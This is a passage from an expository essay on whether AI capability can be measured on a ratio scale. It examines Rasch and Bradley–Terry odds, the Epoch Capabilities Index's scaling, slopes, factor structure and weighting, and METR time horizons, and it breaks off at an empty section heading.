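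Sport shows how much a ratio of ability can depend on the power to which the odds are raised. Hamilton and colleagues consider a contest that goes on until one side is a given number of successes ahead. If the better player's odds of winning are 2:1 when a lead of one is enough, they are 8:1 when the winner needs a lead of three and about 1,000:1 when the winner needs a lead of ten. The players' abilities are the same in each case, but Bradley–Terry strengths fitted to each kind of contest would differ by a factor of two, eight or about a thousand.

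In some sports we can also measure the performance itself. Suppose two javelin throwers compete on one throw each, and one throws twice as far as the other on average. If their distances follow a Weibull distribution, a standard statistical curve for positive quantities, the better thrower's odds of winning are the ratio of the average distances raised to some power, which is higher when the throwers are more consistent. If the power is 1, the odds are 2:1, and if it is 5, they are 32:1. Odds of 2:1 could therefore mean that one athlete throws twice as far, or that both are very consistent and one throws 15% farther. We could find out which by measuring the throws. Success rates on AI tasks also give us odds, but we have no such measurement of the underlying performance.

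The shape of the curve is also partly a choice. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative to Bradley–Terry, uses the normal distribution, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the two usually fit data about equally well. Suppose B succeeds 67% of the time on tasks where A succeeds 50% of the time. Under the normal curve, the same lead means that B succeeds 19.7% of the time where A succeeds 10%, and 95.7% where A succeeds 90%. Doubling A's odds would give 18.2% and 94.7%, so it would take a lot of data to detect the difference. But where A succeeds 1% of the time, the normal curve has B succeeding 2.9% of the time, which is almost three times A's odds. If the normal curve is the right one, B's odds are therefore not a constant multiple of A's, even though B's lead is constant.

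### Interval scale or ratio scale?

Psychometricians have disagreed for decades about what kind of scale the Rasch model provides. Rasch claimed a ratio scale, and thought that testers could measure a child's reading accuracy as objectively as the child's weight. *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* makes a similar claim for the log-odds unit. *The Differences Between Scores and Measures* treats the distinction as less important, since logarithms turn any ratio scale into an interval scale, and calls the zero of a ratio scale "more theoretical than practical". That point is fair, though limited. Nobody has ever tested a person with zero strength, which corresponds to minus infinity on the logarithmic scale.

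Van der Linden (1993), in *Measurement Scale in the Rasch Model*, found a paradox in which the usual test gives the same model two incompatible kinds of scale. The test is to ask which changes to the scale leave the model's fit intact. In the logarithmic form, we can add a constant to every ability and difficulty, but it seems we can't multiply them by a constant, so the unit looks absolute and the zero arbitrary. In another form, the zero looks absolute and the unit arbitrary.

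Van der Linden answers that neither list of changes is complete. If we take a graph of success rates against ability and stretch the ability axis in some places and squeeze it in others, people's positions on the axis change but their chances of success on each question stay the same, so the fit is just as good. He concludes that we should consider the largest class of changes that preserve the fit, and that the scale is therefore only ordinal.

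By contrast, Rebecca Freund argues in her 2019 doctoral thesis, *Rasch and Rationality*, that an attribute is ratio-scale if it behaves as the Rasch model predicts, and interval-scale if it behaves as predicted by the two-parameter model, which also gives each question its own discrimination. Her first two papers treat the odds and logarithmic forms of the models separately, and add "difference scales" to Stevens's scheme. On these scales, adding a constant to every value is allowed but multiplying by a constant is not. Her third paper turns to classifications in which the form of the model makes no difference, including the mathematician Otto Hölder's 1901 distinction between magnitudes, such as lengths, and points on a line.

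If each question has its own discrimination, we can halve all the abilities and difficulties on the logarithmic scale and double all the discriminations without changing any prediction. This replaces every ratio of abilities with its square root, because halving a logarithm means taking a square root. The Rasch model fixes the ratios only because its formula sets the discrimination of every question to 1. Setting it to 2 for all of them, and halving the abilities and difficulties, would predict the same results.

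If we take the Rasch formula as given, abilities have fixed ratios, which are ratios of odds, but this isn't so if we can rewrite the formula. A good fit to the data doesn't justify keeping the formula as it is. It also doesn't automatically establish a conjoint measurement of ability, although *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* argues that the model could in principle provide one.

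### From answering maths questions to being good at maths

Gregory Lewis, a critic of METR's chart whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, argued in 2026 that defining "ability" as odds would give us a proper scale, but for the wrong quantity. We might know the ratio of two systems' odds of answering maths questions correctly, but that isn't the ratio of their abilities at maths.

Lewis separates the step from a measurement to the thing it measures, such as from a test score to the tendency to answer such questions correctly, from the step from there to what we care about, such as being good at maths. If we only want to know who is better, both steps can be loose. A person who scores higher on a maths test is probably better at maths, even if the test is mediocre. But if we want to know how many times better, both steps have to be close to exact laws, because any nonlinearity in either step changes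 the ratio.

Sprinting passes this test. Someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional sprinter. Football fails it because a player who runs 10% faster isn't 10% better at football, even though we can measure running speed on a ratio scale and faster players are better, other things being equal.

The Rasch model can at best establish the first step. In one of Lewis's examples, one person gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test and another gets 4. Their odds of a correct answer are 3:2 and 2:3, so the first has 2.25 times the odds of the second. Lewis says it wouldn't follow that the first person is 2.25 times as good at maths, even if the test were representative of maths questions in general. Similarly, a model that beats another on coding problems 99.9% of the time has odds of about 1,000:1, but few people would call it a thousand times better at coding.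 In the javelin example, if both throwers are consistent enough for the power to be 10, one who throws twice as far as the other has odds of 2^10, or about 1,000:1.

Lewis's objection doesn't depend on ability being something hidden inside the system. It is enough that "maths" covers more than the questions on the test. One could reply that being good at maths is just a tendency to get maths right, so there is no second step to take. This reply would work better if everyone agreed on which problems count and how much, and if one multiplier held for all of them. A system might have twice another's odds of success on school algebra and only half its odds on finding new proofs.

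Lewis thinks that games largely escape the objection. How good you are at chess is very nearly the same thing as how likely you are to win your games, so there is hardly any second step. That makes competitive games the best case for ratios of ability based on odds. Even so, he sees several limits:

- Many games stop making sense if a player tries to lose, so nobody can actually reach the zero of the scale. At the other end, perfect play sets a ceiling.
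- Luck plays a larger part in some games than in others. The stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, and poker and backgammon involve more luck than chess does. The same lead in skill would therefore give different odds.
- A computer chess program might never lose to a human, even over millions of games. We would be reluctant to call it millions of times better at chess, let alone infinitely better. It does find moves that no human would, but most of its record comes from never making the kind of clear mistake that loses a game.

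Games between two top programs have the opposite problem. Neither program makes serious mistakes, so they nearly always draw from the normal starting position. Organisers therefore start the games from positions that already favour one side, to see which program is better at winning with the advantage and avoiding defeat without it.

The choice of starting positions can change the ratio a lot. Suppose the better program wins 2% of games from the normal starting position and draws the rest. Its score is 51%, and its odds are 1.04:1. If it wins 30% of games from the unbalanced positions and draws the rest, its score is 65% and its odds are 1.86:1. Both ratios come from the same two programs playing chess. Lewis asks whether the unbalanced games capture another part of chess ability, or whether the programs are no longer really playing chess.

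## Can scores on many tests be merged into one capability number?

If a ratio between two chess programs can depend on someone's choice of openings, combining many tests may be safer, because no single choice would matter much. The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which gives each AI model one number. The research institute Epoch AI calculates it from the results of about 200 models on dozens of standard sets of test tasks, called benchmarks (41, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*). OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130, but a score 15% higher does not necessarily mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable.

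### How the index works

A benchmark can only tell models apart within a limited range. Two weak models will both score 0% on a hard benchmark even if one is much better than the other, and two strong models will both score close to 100% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore put models and benchmarks on one scale, using this formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

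C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and the slope α is the benchmark's discrimination. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above it should score 88%. This is item response theory's two-parameter model, which becomes the Rasch model if every slope is 1.

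The formula lets us compare models that have no test in common. Suppose model X scored 50% and model Y scored 73% on one benchmark, while Y scored 50% and model Z scored 73% on another. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Y is one unit above X and Z is one unit above Y. We can then predict that X would score 27% on the second benchmark and that Z would score 88% on the first.

But if the second benchmark has a slope of 2, Z is only half a unit above Y. To work out that slope, we need scores on the benchmark from at least two models whose capabilities we already know from other tests. Such overlaps are scarce. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used a least-squares fit, which adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimize the squared differences between predicted and actual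 scores. They also added a small penalty for extreme estimates.

According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models can't score highly on it. Chess ratings have the same apparent circularity, since a strong player is someone who beats strong players. As a result, the numbers only describe models and benchmarks relative to one another.

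In 2026 Epoch AI moved to a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the published figure is the average of that range, with a 90% interval around it. The new version also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%. The formula for the expected score has not changed, so the intervals cover noise in the scores but not the possibility that the formula is wrong.

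### The zero and the unit

Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero and a unit for the original scale, because the predicted scores don't change if we shift all the capabilities and difficulties by the same amount, or rescale them and adjust the slopes to match. They set the zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, and fixed the unit by setting that benchmark's slope to 1. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on this scale, and the much older GPT-4 had 1.60. For the public index, Epoch AI instead set Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

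Rescaling alone thus raised GPT-5's score from about 2.7 to 150. Converting the original estimates to the new scale, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the lower anchor, puts GPT-4 at 119. GPT-5's score therefore falls from 1.66 times GPT-4's to 1.26 times. The relative sizes of gaps between models don't change, so OpenAI's o1-mini is 53% of the way from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on both scales.

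Epoch AI, which built the index, writes in its guide that the scale is arbitrary and that absolute values are "meaningless by themselves". Using the index to call GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet goes against that guidance.

Exponentiating the index, as one can do with Elo ratings, doesn't produce a ratio either. GPT-5 is 16 times as capable as Claude 3.5 Sonnet if every five points count as a doubling, but four times as capable if every ten do, and the benchmark scores fit both versions equally well.

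### Equal gaps and unequal slopes

Epoch AI describes its index's scale as linear, so in theory a jump from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as a jump from 140 to 150. It adds that other things we care about may not change linearly with the index. For example, when the index came out, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon.

The formula gives this claim a precise meaning. Going from 100 to 110 raises the expected score on a benchmark of difficulty 105 by as much as going from 140 to 150 raises it on a benchmark of difficulty 145, provided that the two benchmarks have the same slope. Real benchmarks have different slopes. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. The last two rows follow from the slopes:

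| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |
| Effect of ten points on the odds | × 2.2 | × 8.2 |
| Points needed to double the odds | 8.7 | 3.3 |

A lead of *g* points therefore multiplies the odds of success by e^(αg), which varies with α, rather than by a constant as in the Rasch model. Someone who says that one model has twice another's odds of success must now also name the benchmark.

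Unequal slopes can arise even if the Rasch model holds for every individual task. Ho and colleagues fit each model's average score on a benchmark, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks have difficulty 0 and half have difficulty 4, all with a slope of 1. When a model's ability rises from 2 to 4, its odds of success on each task increase 7.4 times. Its average score rises from 50% to 74%, so the odds calculated from that average increase only 2.9 times. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks therefore appears to have a lower slope than its individual tasks do.

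The averages don't follow a logistic curve either. If the same model improves by another two units, from 4 to 6, its average score rises to 94%. Anyone who fits a logistic curve to this benchmark will conclude that the second improvement was 1.6 times as large as the first, although both were two units.

### How the curve sets the gaps

The logistic curve is only one possible link function. Suppose three models score 50%, 75% and 95% on a benchmark. The size of the capability gap between the second and third models, relative to the gap between the first and second, depends on which link function is used.

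| Curve | From 50% to 75% | From 75% to 95% | Second gap as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.10 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| Normal | 0.67 | 0.97 | 1.4 |
| Asymmetric, approaching 100% quickly | 0.69 | 0.77 | 1.1 |
| Asymmetric, approaching 100% slowly | 0.88 | 1.72 | 2.0 |

All four curves reproduce the three scores exactly. The middle columns use a different unit in each row, but the comparison in the last column doesn't depend on the unit, and an interval scale is supposed to determine comparisons of that kind.

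Many overlapping benchmarks let us rule out some curves, but only if we assume that all the benchmarks share one curve, apart from its centre and steepness. There are reasons to doubt this. Ho and colleagues note that mistakes in a benchmark can keep even the best models below 100%, and that guessing earns about 25% on four-option questions. The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the curve, as the imaginary benchmark shows.

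Suppose we drop the assumption and let each benchmark have its own curve, as long as a more capable model never has a lower expected score. We can then take three models at 130, 140 and 150, move the middle one to 131, and redraw every benchmark's curve to match. All the predicted scores stay the same, but the two gaps, which were equal, are now 1 and 19, so only the order of the models is meaningful. Psychometricians use statistical models of this kind, called Mokken scales, when they don't want to assume a particular curve.

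Even the order of models can be uncertain. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and calculated a range of plausible ranks for each model. For the five highest-scoring models on each latent capability, every range included first place, and many spanned dozens or hundreds of positions. Most of those models were variants of a few base models, which made them much harder to rank than models as different as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

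### What the 0.97 correlation shows

The index values correlate at about 0.97 with the models' ranks. A chart of the ranks would therefore look much the same, even though ranks don't measure the gaps between models. This could be a sign that the index is little more than a ranking.

A high correlation between capability scores and their ranks doesn't establish that the scores lack real intervals. Any set of values that follows a bell curve correlates with its own ranks at about 0.98, and evenly spaced values correlate perfectly. Daily temperatures could give a similar figure, even though temperature has real intervals.

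But the correlation also doesn't show that the gaps between models are right. Five models with index values of 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150 correlate perfectly with their ranks. If we count every five points as a doubling, the values become 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256, and the correlation falls to 0.83, though the order and the predicted scores don't change. A high correlation therefore shows that Epoch AI's scale spreads the models out fairly evenly, which is partly a result of the curve it uses. For the same reason, a smooth-looking chart of the index is poor evidence that the gaps are right.

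### Is there one ability to measure?

So far we have assumed that each model has a single capability, C, that the benchmarks measure. Ho and colleagues assume this for simplicity and say that it is "of course not the case". The assumption still works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the formula explains 81% of the variation on average. Its errors follow a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

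Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The psychologist Charles Spearman found a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904, which led him to propose a general factor of intelligence, *g*.

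Several groups have looked for such a factor in AI models by measuring how much of the variance in benchmark scores a single dimension explains. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* did this in 2025 with the data behind the index. The first dimension was general. The second, which was barely distinguishable from noise, separated models that were good at long, independent tasks but weak at vision and mathematics from models with the opposite profile. It was named "Claudiness" because Claude models were at one end of it.

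*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a single factor in ten widely used benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues, 2026) collected 65 models' answers to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, and its preliminary factor analysis also supported a general factor. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) followed the general factor over time, using major releases from six companies.

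| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |

| Sha and Zhao | 4,576 | 6 benchmarks | 75.6% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 benchmarks | 90% |

Krakauer compares the 90% with the 66% that Ilić and Gignac found in a 2024 analysis of 591 models, and with the 40 to 60% typical of human tests. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. This could mean that models are becoming more specialised, but the later group contains only four models.

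These percentages are strong evidence that benchmark scores rise and fall together. They are weaker evidence of a single underlying ability, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Suppose a model's coding and mathematics scores both depend on its release date and on its developers' separate work on each subject. If release date contributes four units of variance to each score and the separate work contributes one, the two scores will have a correlation of 0.8, and one dimension will account for 90% of their variance, even though the scores are unrelated among models released on the same day.

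Sha and Zhao found an even larger change of this kind in real data. Across all 4,576 models, scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, correlated at about 0.5 with scores on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories. In a selected group of 188 models, the correlation was −0.64. They attribute the difference to model size, because larger models do better on both tests.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test of the single-number assumption. It compared six possible structures for the results of more than 4,000 models on the same leaderboard. It found a strong and stable general factor, but concluded that a purely one-dimensional model was untenable, and it preferred a structure with a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. Instruction tuning was associated with a higher score on the instruction-following factor and a lower score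 on the MuSR factor. When models were ranked by the general factor alone, about 90% of the top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model from the top 1% stayed in the top 1%.

Krumdick and colleagues used a new AI model's answers to only 16 questions to predict its scores on 112 tasks it had not yet taken. A statistical model that rated the AI model on several abilities was off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and it predicted the scores better than a version that used one ability. The several abilities still included a general one.

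Epoch AI describes two ways a strong general factor could arise. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, there are many separate abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Krakauer draws a similar distinction between a general factor that only summarises correlations and one that causes them. Epoch AI takes the second dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's focus on coding didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

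In the contingent world, there is no single quantity that one model could have twice as much of. In the deep world there might be, but we couldn't get its ratios from the factor analyses, because they usually start by standardising the scores, which removes the zero and the unit.

### Several abilities and no fixed axes

Adding people to the comparison makes a single number much less plausible. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) estimates the abilities of AI models and several groups of humans together. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. On GPQA Diamond, a science benchmark, skilled generalists scored 22%, which is below chance, and the best model scored 94.6%. A single index can't rank these people and models correctly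 on both kinds of test.

The four axes (fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge, agentic tasks and older question-answering tests) predicted scores left out of the fit much better than a single axis did. But the scores alone didn't determine the axes. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything. Even with these assumptions, the human groups were placed differently in four of the ten runs.

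More data would help, but part of the problem is mathematical. Suppose we describe each model by its coding ability and its mathematics ability. We could instead use their sum and difference. A benchmark that depends only on coding would then depend equally on both, because coding ability is half the sum plus half the difference, and every prediction would stay the same. With several abilities, we therefore choose the axes as well as the zero and unit. *SkillEval* (2026) describes this kind of ambiguity as a known weakness of multidimensional models and proposes human-readable skills to make the estimates more stable.

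The choice of tests also affects how many abilities researchers find. *ADELE technical blog* reports that one early analysis of language models found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) while another found only one, and attributes the conflict partly to test collections that weren't diverse enough. Haznitrama and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In a small group of models, scores on visual pattern puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the average score on the usual benchmarks.

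### The weighting problem

Suppose we could measure each ability on a perfect ratio scale. In an hour, A completes 2 standard coding jobs and B completes 1, while A solves 3 standard maths problems and B solves 6. A is twice as good as B at coding and half as good at mathematics. The overall ratio of A to B depends on how much weight coding gets and on which average we use:

| Weight on coding | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
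|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.41 | 1.73 |

To get the middle row, we average 2 and 3 for A and 1 and 6 for B. The arithmetic means are 2.5 and 3.5, so A is 0.71 times as good as B. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product, is √6 for both, so A and B are equally good. The harmonic means are 2.4 for A and 1.71 for B, so A is 1.4 times as good.

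The right average can depend on what a customer needs. A customer who gives each system half an hour of coding and half an hour of mathematics will get 2.5 pieces of work from A and 3.5 from B, as the arithmetic mean implies. A customer who needs equal numbers of coding jobs and maths problems will wait 50 minutes per pair for A and 70 minutes for B, so A is 1.4 times as fast, as the harmonic mean implies. The ratio of the systems' geometric means has the advantage of staying the same if we count half-problems instead of whole ones, but the geometric mean still needs weights and matches neither customer's results.

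The Epoch Capabilities Index also weights benchmarks, although nobody sets the weights by hand. Epoch AI explains that the index gives more weight to benchmarks that carry more signal. A subject also gets more weight when it has more benchmarks. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrarily splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. Suppose a model's coding results alone would put it at 145 and its mathematics results alone at 155. With one benchmark of each kind and equal slopes, the fit would put it near 150. Splitting the coding benchmark would lower that to about 148, even though the model and the questions were the same.

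Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for subjects such as mathematics and software engineering. A model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall, which means that its mathematics results are what one would expect from a model with an overall score of 160. These indices avoid averaging across subjects, but *SkillEval* shows that averaging within a subject can also hide differences. For example, two models that score 63% and 65% on a mathematics benchmark may differ greatly in algebra and geometry.

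On the Open LLM Leaderboard, the choice of weights often decides which model comes first. Sha and Zhao gave the six benchmarks random weights and found that the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights was 441st out of 4,576 on MATH. Two of the six benchmarks gave nearly the same ranking, so equal weights counted nearly the same ability twice. In the group of 188 models, MATH and MuSR had a correlation of −0.64. Sha and Zhao proved that when two benchmarks have that correlation, no combination with positive weights can have a correlation above 0.42 with both.

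## Does a doubled time horizon mean doubled capability?

METR's time horizon is the strongest everyday case for a ratio claim about AI because it is measured in units of time. Time has a true zero, so two hours is twice as long as one, whereas a capability index has a zero and a unit that somebody chose. If one system can do tasks twice as long as another can, it seems natural to call it twice as capable.

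### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures each task's length by timing people who try to finish it as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that one person completes in one hour and another in four counts as two hours long.

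METR then gives an AI system the same instructions and six independent attempts at each task. It fits a logistic curve that relates the system's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The system's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a system works for two hours. It also doesn't mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated attempts in METR's data, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. The figure would be about 60% if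 attempts were independent and only task length mattered.

The seven-month doubling time came from METR's first set of 170 tasks and covered 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, extended the set to 228 tasks. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days with the new set and 165 days with the old one. Kinniment and colleagues updated the time-horizon chart in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that the horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

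### Twice the horizon and twice the odds

In the shared-rate model described earlier, every system's log-odds of success fall at the same rate as tasks get longer. In symbols:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂ *t*

Here *t* is the human time, α depends on the system, and β is the amount by which the log-odds fall each time the human time doubles. When *t* equals the system's horizon *h*, the odds are 1:1 and the log-odds are zero, so α = β log₂ *h*. Substituting this for α gives β log₂(*h*/*t*). Since log₂ *x* is ln *x* divided by ln 2, we can undo the logarithm:

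odds of success = (*h*/*t*)^(β/ln 2)

Doubling *h* therefore multiplies the odds by 2^(β/ln 2), or e^β, on every task. This is 2 only if β equals ln 2, which is about 0.69. The table shows what happens for three slopes if A has a one-hour horizon and B has a two-hour horizon:

| Slope β | A on a one-hour task | B on a one-hour task | B's odds as a multiple of A's | A's 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
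| 0.35 | 50% | 59% | 1.4 | 4 minutes |
| 0.69 | 50% | 67% | 2 | 15 minutes |
| 1.39 | 50% | 80% | 4 | 30 minutes |

In the last row, one person could call B twice as capable because its horizon is twice as long, and another could call it four times as capable because its odds are four times as high. They would still agree about both systems' chances of success on every task. Both ratios come from the same curve, and the odds ratio is a power of the horizon ratio.

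The last column gives a way to find the slope. If a system's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, doubling the horizon also doubles the odds of success on a given task. If it is a fifth, doubling multiplies the odds by only 1.8.

The statement "B's horizon is twice A's" is better defined than similar statements about a capability index. It stays true whether we measure in minutes, hours or working weeks, and we can't square the horizons without giving up the claim that they are lengths of human work. It is also a claim about task outcomes, namely that B has an even chance of success on tasks twice as long as those on which A has an even chance. To conclude that B is twice as capable, we have to decide that capability is proportional to the horizon rather than to its square root or logarithm, and we can't settle that from the success rates.

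### Two short tasks and one long task

Minutes can be added together, so a law connecting them with success could fix the power, as adding volumes does for mass. But joining two separate tasks doesn't make a longer task in METR's sense. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that you can understand only if you remember the earlier attempts.

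A system with a one-hour horizon completes two one-hour tasks 25% of the time if its attempts are independent. For a single two-hour task, the three slopes in the table predict success rates of 41%, 33% and 20%.

The two results would always match if systems made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work. For a system with horizon *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* would then be ½ to the power *t*/*h*. Completing a two-hour task would be as hard as completing two one-hour tasks, and a system with twice the horizon would make fatal errors half as often. "Twice" would have nearly as definite a meaning as it has for the lengths of rods.

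A constant error rate implies that every system's 80% horizon is 32% of its 50% horizon, so the ratio between two systems' horizons has to be the same at both success rates. METR's figures for two Anthropic models don't fit this. According to Gregory Lewis, who objected to defining ability as odds, Claude Opus 4.6 had 2.5 times the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 50% success but only 1.4 times at 80%. Those estimates are noisy, so they don't rule out a constant error rate, but they also don't establish the law that a ratio claim would need.

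### Several horizons for one system

The ratio between two systems' time horizons can depend on the success rate used to define them, because METR's headline method fits a separate slope for each system. METR has cautioned that its curve has too few parameters to fit high and low success rates separately. A system's 80% horizon can therefore fall when the system improves on very long tasks that it completes about 20% of the time.

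Lewis discusses an even odder case, in which editing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds on all the short tasks it failed lowers its 50% horizon by about 25%. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. A system can therefore do better on some tasks and no worse on any, and still get a shorter horizon. This couldn't happen if the slope were fixed in advance, because extra successes could then only raise the system's α.

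People also fail more often on longer tasks, so it is unclear why AI systems should have to meet the same success rate at every length. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* argues for a human-relative horizon instead, and warns against treating METR's trend at a fixed success rate as a direct measure of progress towards human level. The figure in its title is more than 800,000 years. It acknowledges that such estimates are very sensitive to which people METR timed, but finds that a stronger human baseline would only move the date of reaching human level from early to late 2026. A human-relative horizon is the task length at which the human and AI success curves cross. When the curves are almost parallel, a small change in either can move that point a very long way, so it would be a mistake to read much into a ratio of such horizons.

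The exact shape of the curve matters less for a 50% horizon than for the gaps in a capability index. A comment on *how to game the metr plot* points out that many curves besides the logistic fit the results reasonably well and still give an exponential trend. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four models that fit METR's results equally well and matched on the past but differed in their forecasts. Fitting choices matter more for the strongest systems, which succeed on most of the tasks available. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its fitting method, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier language models changed less.

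### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

So far we have assumed that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether it goes from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption in October 2026. They replaced the straight line with a curve *f*:

log-odds of success = α − β *f*(log₂ *t*)

The curve was a spline, made of smoothly joined pieces. It could bend to fit the data, as long as longer tasks never came out easier on average. In a second version, each task's difficulty could also lie above or below the curve, and tasks from the same family could be unusually hard or easy together.

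The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. On average, tasks that take people half an hour were barely harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each doubling of the human time lowers a system's log-odds of success by 0.2 on the flat stretch and by 0.7 above it. A tenfold increase in human time is 3.3 doublings. To move its horizon from 3 minutes to 30, the system must raise its log-odds by 0.66, which multiplies its odds on every task by 1.9. To move its horizon from 30 minutes to five hours, it must raise its log-odds by 2.3, which multiplies its odds by ten.

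The result also means that a large ratio of horizons can correspond to a small difference in outcomes. With the same invented slope, a system with a 15-minute horizon would succeed 59% of the time on tasks where a system with a 4-minute horizon succeeds 50% of the time. The difference would be smaller on other tasks. The first system's horizon is almost four times as long, yet a user might struggle to tell the two apart. In Nguyen and Fithian's estimates for real systems, too, the step from a 4-minute horizon to a 15-minute one changes the success rate at every task length by much less than other steps do.

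A more flexible curve will always fit the data it was made from at least as well as a straight line, so Nguyen and Fithian tested their curves on data left out of the fitting. They split the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group using curves fitted to the other four. Because each family stayed whole, no curve was tested on a close variant of a task it had been fitted to. They scored the predictions in four ways, each under three task weightings, and both versions of the spline did better than the straight line on all 12 measures.

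Most of the improvement in predictive accuracy came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, as one would expect if the flat stretch is real. Some of these systems' new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. For most individual systems, though, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise, and for the strongest systems the straight line and the two splines gave nearly the same curve. The flat stretch is therefore a serious problem for comparisons involving GPT-4 and its contemporaries, but not for comparisons between two systems with horizons of several hours.

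The human times in METR's data only go up to about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that. If difficulty levels off again between one week and one month, a modest improvement could quadruple a system's horizon, whereas a large improvement could leave the horizon almost unchanged if difficulty rises steeply there.

### Abilities labelled in minutes

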